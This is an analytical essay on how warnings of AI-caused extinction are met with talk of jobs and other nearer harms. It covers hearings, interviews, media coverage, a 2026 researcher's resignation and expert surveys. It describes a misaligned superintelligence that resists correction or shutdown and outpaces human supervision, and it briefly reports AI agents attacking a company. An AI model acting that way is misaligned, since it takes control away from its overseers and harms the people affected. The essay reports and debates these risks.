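# The "Don't Look Up" problem: why warnings of catastrophe are met with questions about nearer harms

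## The film, the pattern and the terms

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity often find that the conversation turns to something else, very often jobs. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, for example, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Blumenthal then suggests that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own biggest long-term nightmare. He asks what Altman's biggest nightmare is and whether he shares the concern.

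Altman said he expected AI to have a significant effect on jobs, but that the effect was hard to predict. He described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as a tool that does tasks and not whole jobs, and he was optimistic about the work of the future. Christina Montgomery of IBM also talked about jobs. Then the third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was. Altman replied that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in a lot of different ways, but he did not mention extinction. The next senator asked about elections.

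A viewer's post, *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, treated Senator Blumenthal's remark as a misunderstanding that Altman didn't correct. A commentary in The Japan Times (2023) presented both men's nightmares together, Blumenthal's about jobs and Altman's about harm to the world, though Altman described his only after Marcus prompted him. The episode is more complicated than a politician refusing to listen, because Blumenthal raised the warning himself, his question left room for a different answer, and Altman, who had given the warning, chose to talk about the smaller subject, jobs.

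Redirection means answering a warning of catastrophe with a question or remark about a nearer-term harm, such as job loss or misinformation. The term doesn't imply a particular motive. Someone may redirect because the larger subject is frightening, because they think jobs are the more serious matter, or because they misunderstood. The term applies only when someone has given a warning. When Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that nobody at a later hearing mentioned extinction or acknowledged any worry beyond jobs, he is describing silence rather than redirection.

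### The film

Some of those who warn of catastrophe use a film to explain this pattern, as Max Tegmark did in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). *Don't Look Up*, a satire that Netflix released in December 2021, follows Kate Dibiasky, a doctoral student who discovers a comet, and her supervisor Randall Mindy, who calculates that it will hit the Earth in about six months. The chance of impact is 99.7%. *Hollywood Can Take On Science Denial*, an astronomer's article in Scientific American, notes that the comet is some nine kilometres across, about the size of the object that wiped out the dinosaurs.

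The two astronomers get twenty minutes with the president. She is pleased to hear that the chance of impact is below 100%, thinks about her election strategy, and decides to "sit tight and assess". They take the news to a popular morning show, which gives more attention to a pop star's breakup and reconciliation. One host asks whether the comet could be made to hit his ex-wife's house in New Jersey. Dibiasky loses her temper, and the hosts explain that their job is to keep bad news light, as Common Dreams (2022) retells the scene. She storms off the set and becomes a meme within minutes. Mindy, who has let the show's stylist trim his beard and keeps to its cheerful tone, comes across well.

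The president changes her mind when newspapers discover her affair with her Supreme Court nominee and she needs a new headline. She announces a mission to knock the comet off course with nuclear weapons. The rockets are already in flight when a technology billionaire, one of her largest donors, finds that the comet contains trillions of dollars' worth of rare-earth elements. She calls the mission off in favour of his untested plan to break the comet up and mine it. The public divides into those who fear the comet, those who expect the mining to create jobs, and those who deny that there is a comet. Once people can see it in the sky, the astronomers campaign under the slogan "Just Look Up". The president answers with "Don't Look Up". In a speech that Skeptical Science quotes, she tells supporters at a rally that the other side looks down on them. The mining plan fails and the comet strikes.

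Parts of the plot don't fit the way people now use it. The television hosts turn from the comet to gossip and jokes rather than to a smaller but real harm, such as unemployment. A senator who asks about millions of lost jobs is easier to defend than a presenter who asks about a pop star. The president uses the comet to distract from a scandal, which is fairly close to what critics of extinction talk complain about in the AI debate.

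### What its makers meant, and how people took it

The director, Adam McKay, and David Sirota, who wrote the story with him, had climate change in mind. They were frustrated at how little coverage it received, and Sirota remarked offhand that it was as if a comet were coming and nobody cared. In Netflix's *Adam McKay Wants to Make Movies for The Now*, McKay linked the title to a feeling that people do not want to hear bad news, and that news has to be enjoyable or titillating. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, a podcaster who believes that AI may soon kill everyone, Sirota said the film is really about whether a society can still focus on what is important, whatever the threat (full conversation in Shapira, *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*).

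Many climate scientists loved the film. Peter Kalmus, in the Irish Examiner's *I'm a climate scientist*, called it the most accurate film he had seen about society's failure to respond to climate breakdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Climate Scientists on 'Don't Look Up'* (2022) reported that climate experts felt "seen", but that the size of the audience mattered more. In the film's second week, viewers watched about 152 million hours of it, then a weekly record for any film on Netflix.

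Gavin Schmidt (2022), in *Don't Look Up*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, recognised the frozen feeling on live television when an interviewer heads off in a bizarre direction, but not the suggestion that scientists are always one moment away from screaming that everyone is doomed. He argued that people communicate in order to change something, that a message of certain doom changes nothing, and that Dibiasky's real message was that people could still act. Schmidt also disagreed with an old idea about scientific advice, that nobody disputes what to do about some dangers, such as an approaching tornado, so experts need only make sure that people know. He thinks every danger involves disputes about values, and he gives political leaders most of the credit or blame.

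Professional critics were less enthusiastic. Rotten Tomatoes, which collects reviews, counted 56% of 305 as positive. Critics often complained that the film was smug, and one, Katherine Cross, wrote that it flatters viewers into feeling like the last sane person alive. McKay told Current Affairs, in *How 'Don't Look Up' Powerfully Exposed the Absurdity of Climate Inaction*, that he had expected bad reviews but not the anger. He said it scared him to talk to journalists who did not seem to know what was going on.

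Cross's complaint applies more strongly to the AI version. The film's audience knows from the start that the comet is real, so anyone who compares himself to the astronomer assumes what his listeners may doubt.

### Four responses that people lump together

Asking about a nearer harm as well as the catastrophe is the mildest form of the pattern. Shapira's interview with Sirota opens with politics and lost jobs, until Shapira raises what he calls an even bigger elephant in the room. Sirota answers him directly. He says the warnings should be front of mind and puts the probability of doom well above 10%, but he also continues to worry about jobs, the climate and nuclear war. He adds that he is no technologist and cannot judge how real the prospect is.

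At the Senate hearing, the questioning turned to the nearer harm, at least until Marcus spoke up. People can make this shift without being reluctant to discuss the catastrophe. Guyon Espiner, a New Zealand broadcaster, wrote in the NZ Herald that he felt as if he had woken up inside *Don't Look Up*. He had just interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI and who puts the chance that it wipes out humanity at up to 20%. Espiner reports the figure, then writes mostly about the jobs his daughter's generation will inherit, the use of AI in newsrooms, and whether children will still want to draw. He plainly takes Hinton seriously, but there is more to say about these nearer concerns.

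Calling the warning a distraction goes further, because the speaker objects to anyone raising the subject. The distraction argument holds that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. Unlike a change of subject, this is a causal claim that researchers can test.

Some warnings are met with laughter. At a White House briefing in 2023, the reporter Peter Doocy read out an expert's prediction that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause in AI development. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, told him that his delivery was "quite something", then said that the administration understood the concerns and had already published a blueprint. This exchange belongs with the other examples because her reply did not address whether the warning was true. It does not strictly fit the definition of redirection, since she named no nearer-term harm.

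### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes the risk that people permanently lose control of their future, even if everyone survives. A disaster that kills millions does not count if the survivors can rebuild.

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for the stage before it, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

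Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue goals that people would endorse. In the common form of the warning, someone builds a superintelligence whose goals differ from ours, and it pursues them so capably that nobody can correct it or switch it off. People would die or lose control of their future as a side effect, even if the system hated no one, much as animals lose their habitat when humans want the land.

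Nearer-term harms are those that AI is causing now or that people expect within a few years, such as job loss, bias, fraud and misinformation. The word "nearer" describes their timing, not their size. It also implies that extinction is further off, which many of those who warn of it would dispute. Shapira told Sirota that humanity has months left, maybe years, and probably not decades. If he is right, extinction could come before much of the unemployment.

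### Fast, slow and disputed

From the first act of the film, everyone who can do the calculation knows roughly when the comet will arrive, and scientists around the world confirm it. Climate change has no single date of arrival, but scientists have been measuring it for decades and it is already doing damage. Kalmus thinks his task is harder than that of the film's scientists, because destruction that unfolds over decades is "glacially slow as far as the news cycle is concerned", and no one can point to it in the sky. The astronomer Rebecca Oppenheimer objected to the metaphor because of this difference between the comet and climate change.

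People disagree about the timing of AI's effects. Marcus told the senators in 2023 that AGI might be 50 years away, and that nobody knew whether machines would take over most jobs in ten years or a hundred. Shapira's estimate in 2026 was far shorter. Sirota, in the same conversation, expected something more gradual, like the frog in warming water. Others reject the danger altogether. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan says he thinks the real risks lie elsewhere. The warnings are no longer obscure. In September 2026 the American public radio programme On the Media devoted an episode to them, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*.

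So "slow-moving" describes climate change well but not the comet, and people disagree about whether it describes AI. People may well neglect climate change because it is slow, but slowness cannot explain why the film's characters neglect a comet that is six months away. McKay had to supply other reasons, chiefly vanity, elections and money. Delay can explain a listener's indifference to AI only if the listener thinks the danger is far off, and some of those who change the subject may think there is no danger at all.

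There are four main explanations for why people so often respond to a warning of extinction with a question about jobs. The first is that they turn to a problem that feels manageable to avoid facing one that doesn't. The second is that their priorities are sound, since the nearer harms are real, are already hurting people and can be remedied, while the catastrophe remains speculative. The third, less flattering to both sides, is that people and editors habitually reach for what is familiar and recent, whether or not it is most important. The fourth is that the two subjects are not separate, because lost jobs, misinformation and concentrated power may be how a catastrophe happens.

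## How interviewers, editors and officials have responded since 2023

At the White House briefing of 30 March 2023, archived by The American Presidency Project, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked about an open letter in which prominent people had warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". He said they wanted the government to regulate AI and asked whether it would. Press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, already dealt with a number of the letter's points. The blueprint sets out principles on safety, civil rights and civil liberties. Jean-Pierre added that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

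Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, who said that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". "Would you agree that does not sound good?" he asked. The room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. Doocy tried again: "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She returned to the blueprint and the process. When he asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said they were taking the matter very seriously and mentioned the comprehensive process for the fifth time. After more laughter about which of them was being dramatic, she thanked him "for the drama" and moved on. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", the detention of an American journalist in Russia.

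Doocy invited the laughter by asking, deadpan, whether the death of everyone sounds good, which nobody can usefully answer. His follow-up was a serious question, and Jean-Pierre had no answer except to cite a document about civil rights and safety principles. Her reply makes the exchange closer to redirection than the laughter suggests.

News outlets covered Peter Doocy's question about AI at a White House briefing either as a funny moment or as a policy story. The Independent put the laughter in its headline, in Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (2023), and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* treated the exchange as comedy. *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, from Doocy's own network, Fox News, focused on whether the White House would ask Congress to regulate AI.

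People who warn about AI circulate a shorter version of the exchange. Shapira opens his interview with David Sirota with a montage in which Doocy says that everyone will die and Jean-Pierre immediately comments on his delivery. The montage leaves out the better question and her answer. Many of the best-known cases of redirection reached the public because someone who felt ignored picked them out as examples, and nobody compiles the occasions when a reporter asked about extinction and an official gave a dull but relevant reply.

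### The extinction statement of May 2023

Two weeks after Senator Blumenthal asked Sam Altman about jobs, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by researchers, executives and other public figures. It called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) printed the sentence in full and noted that the statement's preamble was more than twice as long. According to the preamble, people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to make this easier.

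Editors at DW and ABC's Good Morning America kept the word "extinction" in their headlines rather than choosing something milder. Good Morning America's *AI experts warn technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the signatories included at least 350 business leaders and public figures.

Officials also responded soberly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the statement, she called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that anyone who wanted its benefits had to reduce its risks first. Her answer could have applied to anything from biased software to extinction, but she gave it seriously. At the briefing just two months earlier, in March, a reporter had read out one researcher's prediction for effect. People who ran AI companies had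 signed the May statement, and their standing probably contributed to the change in tone, although two answers from one press secretary can't establish that.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the question about college

Interviews with Geoffrey Hinton have turned to careers and advice for the young. Guyon Espiner's newspaper article about him, for example, included worries about a daughter's working life. Another interview, from July 2025, shows why the order of the questions matters.

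The journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Hinton for half an hour in front of a conference audience. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Thompson first asks whether things are going in the right direction. Hinton says they are probably getting worse, because regulation is slow and very little is being done about the existential threat. Thompson takes up the existential threat first. He raises the view of Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, that current systems are too limited to become so dangerous, and then a finding by Apple researchers that reasoning models broke down on very hard problems. He asks whether Hinton still puts the chance of catastrophe at about 20% in the next 20 years. Hinton says that is more or less right, but calls such numbers "just gut feelings".

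Hinton has compared AI to a cute tiger cub that will grow up. Thompson asks him to explain how the cub "will devour everyone in this room", and they joke about whether Hinton means a 20% chance of eating everybody or a certainty of eating 20% of them. People laugh at this kind of exchange, as they did in the White House, but here the joke clarifies the estimate and Hinton goes on to explain the mechanism.

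Later, Thompson and Hinton discuss inequality, what people can do for a living once machines replace intellectual work, and Hinton's mistaken 2016 forecast that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. Thompson then asks what his son, who is in the audience, should study. Hinton recommends a broad liberal education with mathematics and science. He adds that the future is incredibly uncertain because nobody has experience of "dealing with things smarter than us".

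Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, had discussed the threat of human extinction at length before his interviewer asked, as a father, about college. Hinton's answer led back to the threat, but a viewer who saw only the last few minutes could mistake the question for an attempt to change the subject. Other interviewers have made extinction the main subject. In October 2025 a Canadian podcast released an episode titled *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025), and its host introduced it by asking what will become of us if we carry on down this path.

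### One interview, question by question

In 2025 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, appeared on *The Diary of a CEO*, a popular interview podcast hosted by Steven Bartlett. The episode's title, which also heads the machine transcript in Sozai's *The AI Safety Expert*, advertises the only five jobs that will remain. This looks like a textbook case of the problem, because Yampolskiy came to warn that everyone may die and the interview was promoted as careers advice.

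Neither man lists five jobs in the interview. Yampolskiy mentions a few niches, such as human accountants for rich people who prefer them, and says that plumbers will last until humanoid robots can do their work. Interviewers often don't write their own titles, so Bartlett's questions are a better guide to what he wanted to know than the title, which more likely reflects what somebody thought would attract viewers.

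The count below excludes the opening trailer and the advertisements. Each turn in which Bartlett asks for an answer counts once, even if it contains several questions. The count omits one-word follow-ups, requests to repeat something, restatements of what Yampolskiy has just said, and objections that Bartlett raises without asking anything. Each turn is classified by the subject of the question, even if the answer was about something else.

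| Subject of the question | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The danger from superintelligence and what to do about it | 21 | The chance of catastrophe; whether someone could pull the plug; whether people should protest |
| Jobs, unemployment and careers | 9 | Whether AI could replace podcasters; what drivers should do; what children should learn |
| Everything else | 33 | Sam Altman's motives; whether we live in a simulation; living forever; Bitcoin |

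The transcript does not label the speakers, and a few questions could be classified differently, but moving several of them to another row would not put jobs ahead of the danger. A narrower definition of the top row would change the result, because only four of its 21 questions are directly about how likely the catastrophe is or how it might happen. The others are about control, sceptics' objections, and what governments or listeners could do.

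Bartlett asked about the danger within the first three minutes, as soon as Yampolskiy said his mission was to stop superintelligence from killing everyone. Seven of the nine questions about jobs came between roughly the eleventh and twenty-sixth minutes, and Yampolskiy had raised that subject himself. When Bartlett asked how the world would look different if AGI arrived in 2027, Yampolskiy talked about free labour and 99% unemployment, though he could have said that it might be the last year anyone was in control. Bartlett followed him, as almost any interviewer would. Altman had similarly answered a question about his worst nightmare at the Senate hearing by talking about work.

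Yampolskiy had co-written a paper on arguments against AI safety, and Bartlett also asked him about one of them, that governments and podcasters have more important things to discuss, such as war. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence that turned out well would help solve the other problems, and one that turned out badly would kill everyone before climate change could. They spent most of the next half hour on the danger and how to avert it. If other topics took time away from extinction in the interview as a whole, they were the idea that we live in a simulation, eternal life and Bitcoin, rather than nearer-term harms.

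Late in the conversation, Yampolskiy said that conference audiences also redirect his warnings. He tells them that they are going to die and have two years left, then takes questions. People ask whether they will lose their jobs, and somebody asks about a sex robot. He called the questions good and interesting and thought the audience clearly understood him, but he thought people treated the talk as a show that ended when they left the room. He was telling the story partly for laughs and may have exaggerated it, but it describes listeners choosing their own questions, with no producer or headline writer involved.

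### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of data. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his thread on X, in which he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

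He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. If anything, executives and senior researchers softened their language in public to sound sensible, but told him privately that they were afraid. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). By then his post had more than 115 million views. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was worried that companies would cut corners as the pressure grew.

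Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on the science of alignment, then publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that people at the company really did believe AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said that current models posed no such threat and that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his reply together with the resignation. Hubinger's estimate was a personal judgement rather than a measurement, but it made it hard to present Coxon as a lone eccentric whom his colleagues thought confused.

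In interviews over the following days, Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that there was no risk of extinction at present, because existing models could break into computer systems and damage infrastructure but were not clever enough to outsmart humanity. He was afraid of a system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Business Today's *Strong chance that we could all die* reports that he told Laura Kuenssberg on the BBC that, at the current rate of progress, there was a strong chance of everyone dying in the immediate future. He also said that some people in the industry were thinking of buying land because they were scared of the instability.

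In the answers that these outlets quote, Coxon talks about extinction, when it might come and what could prevent it. Editors mostly kept to that subject. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, and Open Magazine, in *AI could kill us all*, both put his claim that AI could kill everyone in their headlines. American public television was more restrained. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) referred to dangers, and a seven-minute PBS News Hour segment the same day, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), referred to catastrophe.

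The story also lasted longer than a day. On 17 September an American news service published Brown's explainer *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), whose summary began with the statement that AI could kill the entire human species. Two days later the coverage was itself a subject of reporting, with an On the Media episode on how extinction had entered the debate, which its producers called "feverish".

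### Other dooms, and the man himself

Those who wanted to set the warning aside said little about jobs or bias, and some of them talked about Coxon instead. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change". People at a Goldman Sachs conference told the BBC that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had rejected Coxon's comments as untrue. The Information called him a doomsayer in the headline of *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, though the article also reported shock waves through the industry. Huang at least denied the claim, while Delangue questioned who is entitled to make it, which did not answer Hubinger, whose job is alignment.

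In the New York Times article *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, Broad and Metz describe several ways AI might destroy humanity, then list it alongside killer asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, solar eruptions, ecological collapse and a sudden ice age. They report that scientists and policy experts see the threats themselves as less of a problem than the human difficulty of keeping them in perspective. James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, tells them that people worry more about aeroplanes than cars because they tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, would worry about an escaped virus long before an escaped AI.

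Hammitt makes a serious argument that people are likely to fear AI too much, because it is unfamiliar and out of their control, whereas people in *Don't Look Up* fear the comet too little. Two researchers who have worked at Oxford add that the fear came before the evidence. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, says he watched the subculture form there and that its members now fit every new event into a story they have told for more than a decade.

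The comparisons in the article are less convincing. Broad and Metz report that NASA puts the risk of a species-threatening asteroid this century at essentially zero, which is a reason to worry about AI before asteroids. For pandemics, they cite a risk of one in 30 over a century from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and describe the threat as low. They leave out the book's estimate for AI, which is about one in ten, Ord's highest for any single danger. A reader who saw both numbers would find it harder to treat AI as just one danger among many.

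The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* responded in the same way, but as a joke. It answered the question in its title with "Get in line", arguing that doomsday is passé because people already live with nuclear weapons, floods, heatwaves and melting glaciers, and watch television through all of it. The editorial does not dispute that AI could destroy humanity. It does not quite recommend indifference either, since it compares the public to a smoker who knows the harm and keeps smoking, and refers to a mass psychosis. Of all the responses to Coxon, it is the closest to the film in tone, and it has much the same target.

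### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Ranking AI among other catastrophes can have an effect similar to redirection, although it is not strictly redirection, because an asteroid is not a nearer-term harm from AI. The listener ends up thinking about something else, and whoever gave the warning has to explain again why this danger deserves attention now. Someone who ranks AI this way still concedes more than someone who asks about jobs, because they accept that extinction could happen. Blumenthal had treated Altman's warning as a misunderstanding about employment, but none of the replies to Coxon described here treated his that way.

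Editors were already putting "risk of extinction" in headlines in May 2023, within weeks of the briefing, so it would be too simple to say that the press laughed in 2023 and listened in 2026. Coxon's story also had news appeal that an argument about superintelligence lacks, because a young man had quit, given up his shares and accused two of the most valuable companies in the world, and a senior colleague then said publicly that he was right. It would take a systematic count of coverage to tell whether journalists had become more willing to discuss extinction or simply had a better story to report. The polls from that autumn are a better guide than the coverage to whether readers were persuaded.

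When nobody had just resigned, the older habit of turning to nearer concerns seems to have survived. In May 2026 the BBC's *Question Time*, in which a studio audience questions politicians and other guests, devoted a programme to AI. Sarkar (2026), in *BBC Question Time Assembled a Panel on AI*, complains that the panel included no opponent of the technology and that everyone on it agreed about challenges for the jobs market and opportunities for those who used AI responsibly. Her account is hostile, and the programme doesn't show a warning being redirected, because the panel heard none. But it is a fair example of where a general discussion of AI could settle at such a time.

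## The case that the nearer-term question is an evasion

Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, published his *Don't Look Up* essay in TIME on 25 April 2023. The institute is the non-profit behind the open letter that came up at the White House briefing a few weeks earlier. Tegmark asks readers to suppose that astronomers have found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Humanity would presumably rush to deflect it. He writes that half of AI researchers give AI the same chance of causing extinction, yet the most influential responses have been "denial, mockery, and resignation".

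Most of the essay lists more than a dozen excuses, which Tegmark rewrites as things people might say about the asteroid. Some say there is no asteroid, meaning superintelligence is impossible because only a brain can be intelligent, and some say it won't arrive for a long time. Others think it is too valuable to deflect, and a few think we deserve it. Some want it to hit the United States first, which is how Tegmark mocks the argument that America must beat China to superintelligence.

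One excuse, "the asteroid will stop before hitting us", is about people who discuss jobs or bias as if AI will reach roughly human ability and then stay there. Tegmark answers with an old argument from the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. If Good is right, a world in which AI can do everyone's job may not last long, and someone who asks what people will do for a living in that world is assuming that it will last.

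### The reply to "more pressing problems"

Tegmark's answer to the distraction argument begins with a long list of nearer-term harms, from surveillance and unemployment to cyberattacks and loneliness. "I support more focus on all of them," he writes. But refusing to discuss superintelligence because of them is, he thinks, like refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change. Step by step, the argument is roughly this:

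1. There is a serious chance that superintelligence will cause human extinction within decades, and people can still reduce that chance.
2. If it happens, nobody will be left to benefit from progress on jobs, bias or anything else.
3. A danger that large deserves public discussion and effort, even when other problems are also serious.
4. People can discuss it and still work on the other problems.
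5. So nearer-term harms are no reason to keep quiet about superintelligence.

This conclusion doesn't imply that jobs are unimportant, or that a senator who asks about them is avoiding anything. Critics who call the warning a distraction deny step 4, and most other critics deny step 1.

Tegmark's charge of evasion also depends on why people ask the nearer-term question, and he offers several explanations. He thinks most people who take AGI seriously are so scared or excited that they talk only about the other risks. He quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and says that most AI researchers, including those who study safety and ethics, get money directly or indirectly from large technology companies. Companies fear regulation, and researchers fear losing their funding. As an example of the resulting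 silence, he cites a statement in which past and present presidents of the largest society of AI researchers endorsed work on many risks but left out superintelligence.

However, Tegmark attributes the Sinclair explanation to "a cynic" and adds that there are more innocent ones, such as well-known cognitive biases. People find it hard to forecast exponential change or to fear something they have never experienced. Someone who asks about jobs for those reasons is making a mistake, if Tegmark is right about the danger, but isn't evading the question. "Evasion" better describes asking about jobs out of fear or self-interest. Tegmark gives examples of both kinds of explanation but no evidence about which is more common.

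### What a small probability is worth

This argument works even if the catastrophe is unlikely. If there is a 1% chance that all 8 billion people die and a 99% chance that nobody does, the expected number of deaths, an average weighted by probability, is 80 million (0.01 × 8 billion).

People deciding where to put their effort need to know both how large an expected loss is and how much they can reduce it, because they may be unable to do much about a large one. If *p* is the probability of extinction and *r* is the share of that risk that some effort would remove, the effort saves *p* × *r* × 8 billion lives on average. For comparison, suppose that the same effort, directed at a nearer-term harm, would certainly save 100,000 lives, a number invented for illustration.

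| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Lives saved if the effort removes a tenth of the risk | Lives saved if it removes a ten-thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 | 80 |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | 8,000 |
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million | 80,000 |
| 99.9% | about 8 billion | about 800 million | about 800,000 |

The top and bottom rows are close to what real people believe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. If the effort against extinction removes a tenth of the risk, the nearer harm takes priority only for someone who shares LeCun's view. If it removes a ten-thousandth, the nearer harm takes priority unless the chance of extinction is above 12.5%, as several people on the list believe. At a 1% chance, the two efforts are equal when the effort against extinction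 removes 1/800 of the risk. So two people who both put the risk at 1% can rank the problems in opposite orders if one thinks public pressure can slow AI companies down and the other doesn't.

Counting deaths also understates most nearer-term harms, since losing a job or being refused a loan by a biased program rarely kills anyone. It understates the catastrophe too, because it leaves out all the people who would never be born. A bigger problem is that this arithmetic favours anyone who can describe a large enough disaster. With 8 billion lives at stake, even an invented danger will outrank most real ones if its inventor can get people to accept a probability of one in a thousand, so it matters a great deal where the probability comes from.

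### "Half of AI researchers"

Tegmark's source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses (17%), some of them partial. Respondents had to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Forty-eight per cent gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. The median probability for that outcome was 5%, and a quarter of respondents gave it zero.

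Tegmark's claim is stronger than that result supports. The question gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome and presupposed the arrival of very capable machines. Five-sixths of the researchers contacted did not reply.

AI Impacts also put two more direct questions to smaller groups, with roughly 150 answers to each. The median probability given for AI advances causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. The median for the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI was 10%, although this is a special case of the first event and so cannot be more probable. AI Impacts suggests that the two groups may have differed by chance, or that the more specific story seemed more plausible.

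Researchers have repeated the survey twice since then:

| When researchers answered | Responses | Median on the direct extinction question | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 5% | 48%, for an "extremely bad" outcome |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 38% to 51%, depending on the question |
| December 2024 | 1,580 after screening | 10% | 51%, for extinction or similar disempowerment |

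*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results, and a peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart gives the same range. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, that about 10% of recipients replied, and that the mean answer to the direct question was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance. These results support Tegmark's "half" better than the survey he cited, although "extinction" still has to include people permanently losing control of their future.

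The response rate was low, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much it can matter who takes part. Before a Harvard event began, its audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey and put the chance of catastrophe at 50.5% on average, compared with a mean of 16.2% in the survey. AI Impacts chooses its sample from lists of published authors, which is much better than asking whoever turns up, but nobody knows what the nine in ten who didn't respond would have said. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys in the series since 2016, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, perhaps partly because the 2022 write-up was so terse.

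The sample probably includes too few of the people closest to the most advanced models, since their employers publish less than they used to. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with some of them, in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. But Palisade Research, which made the series, found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

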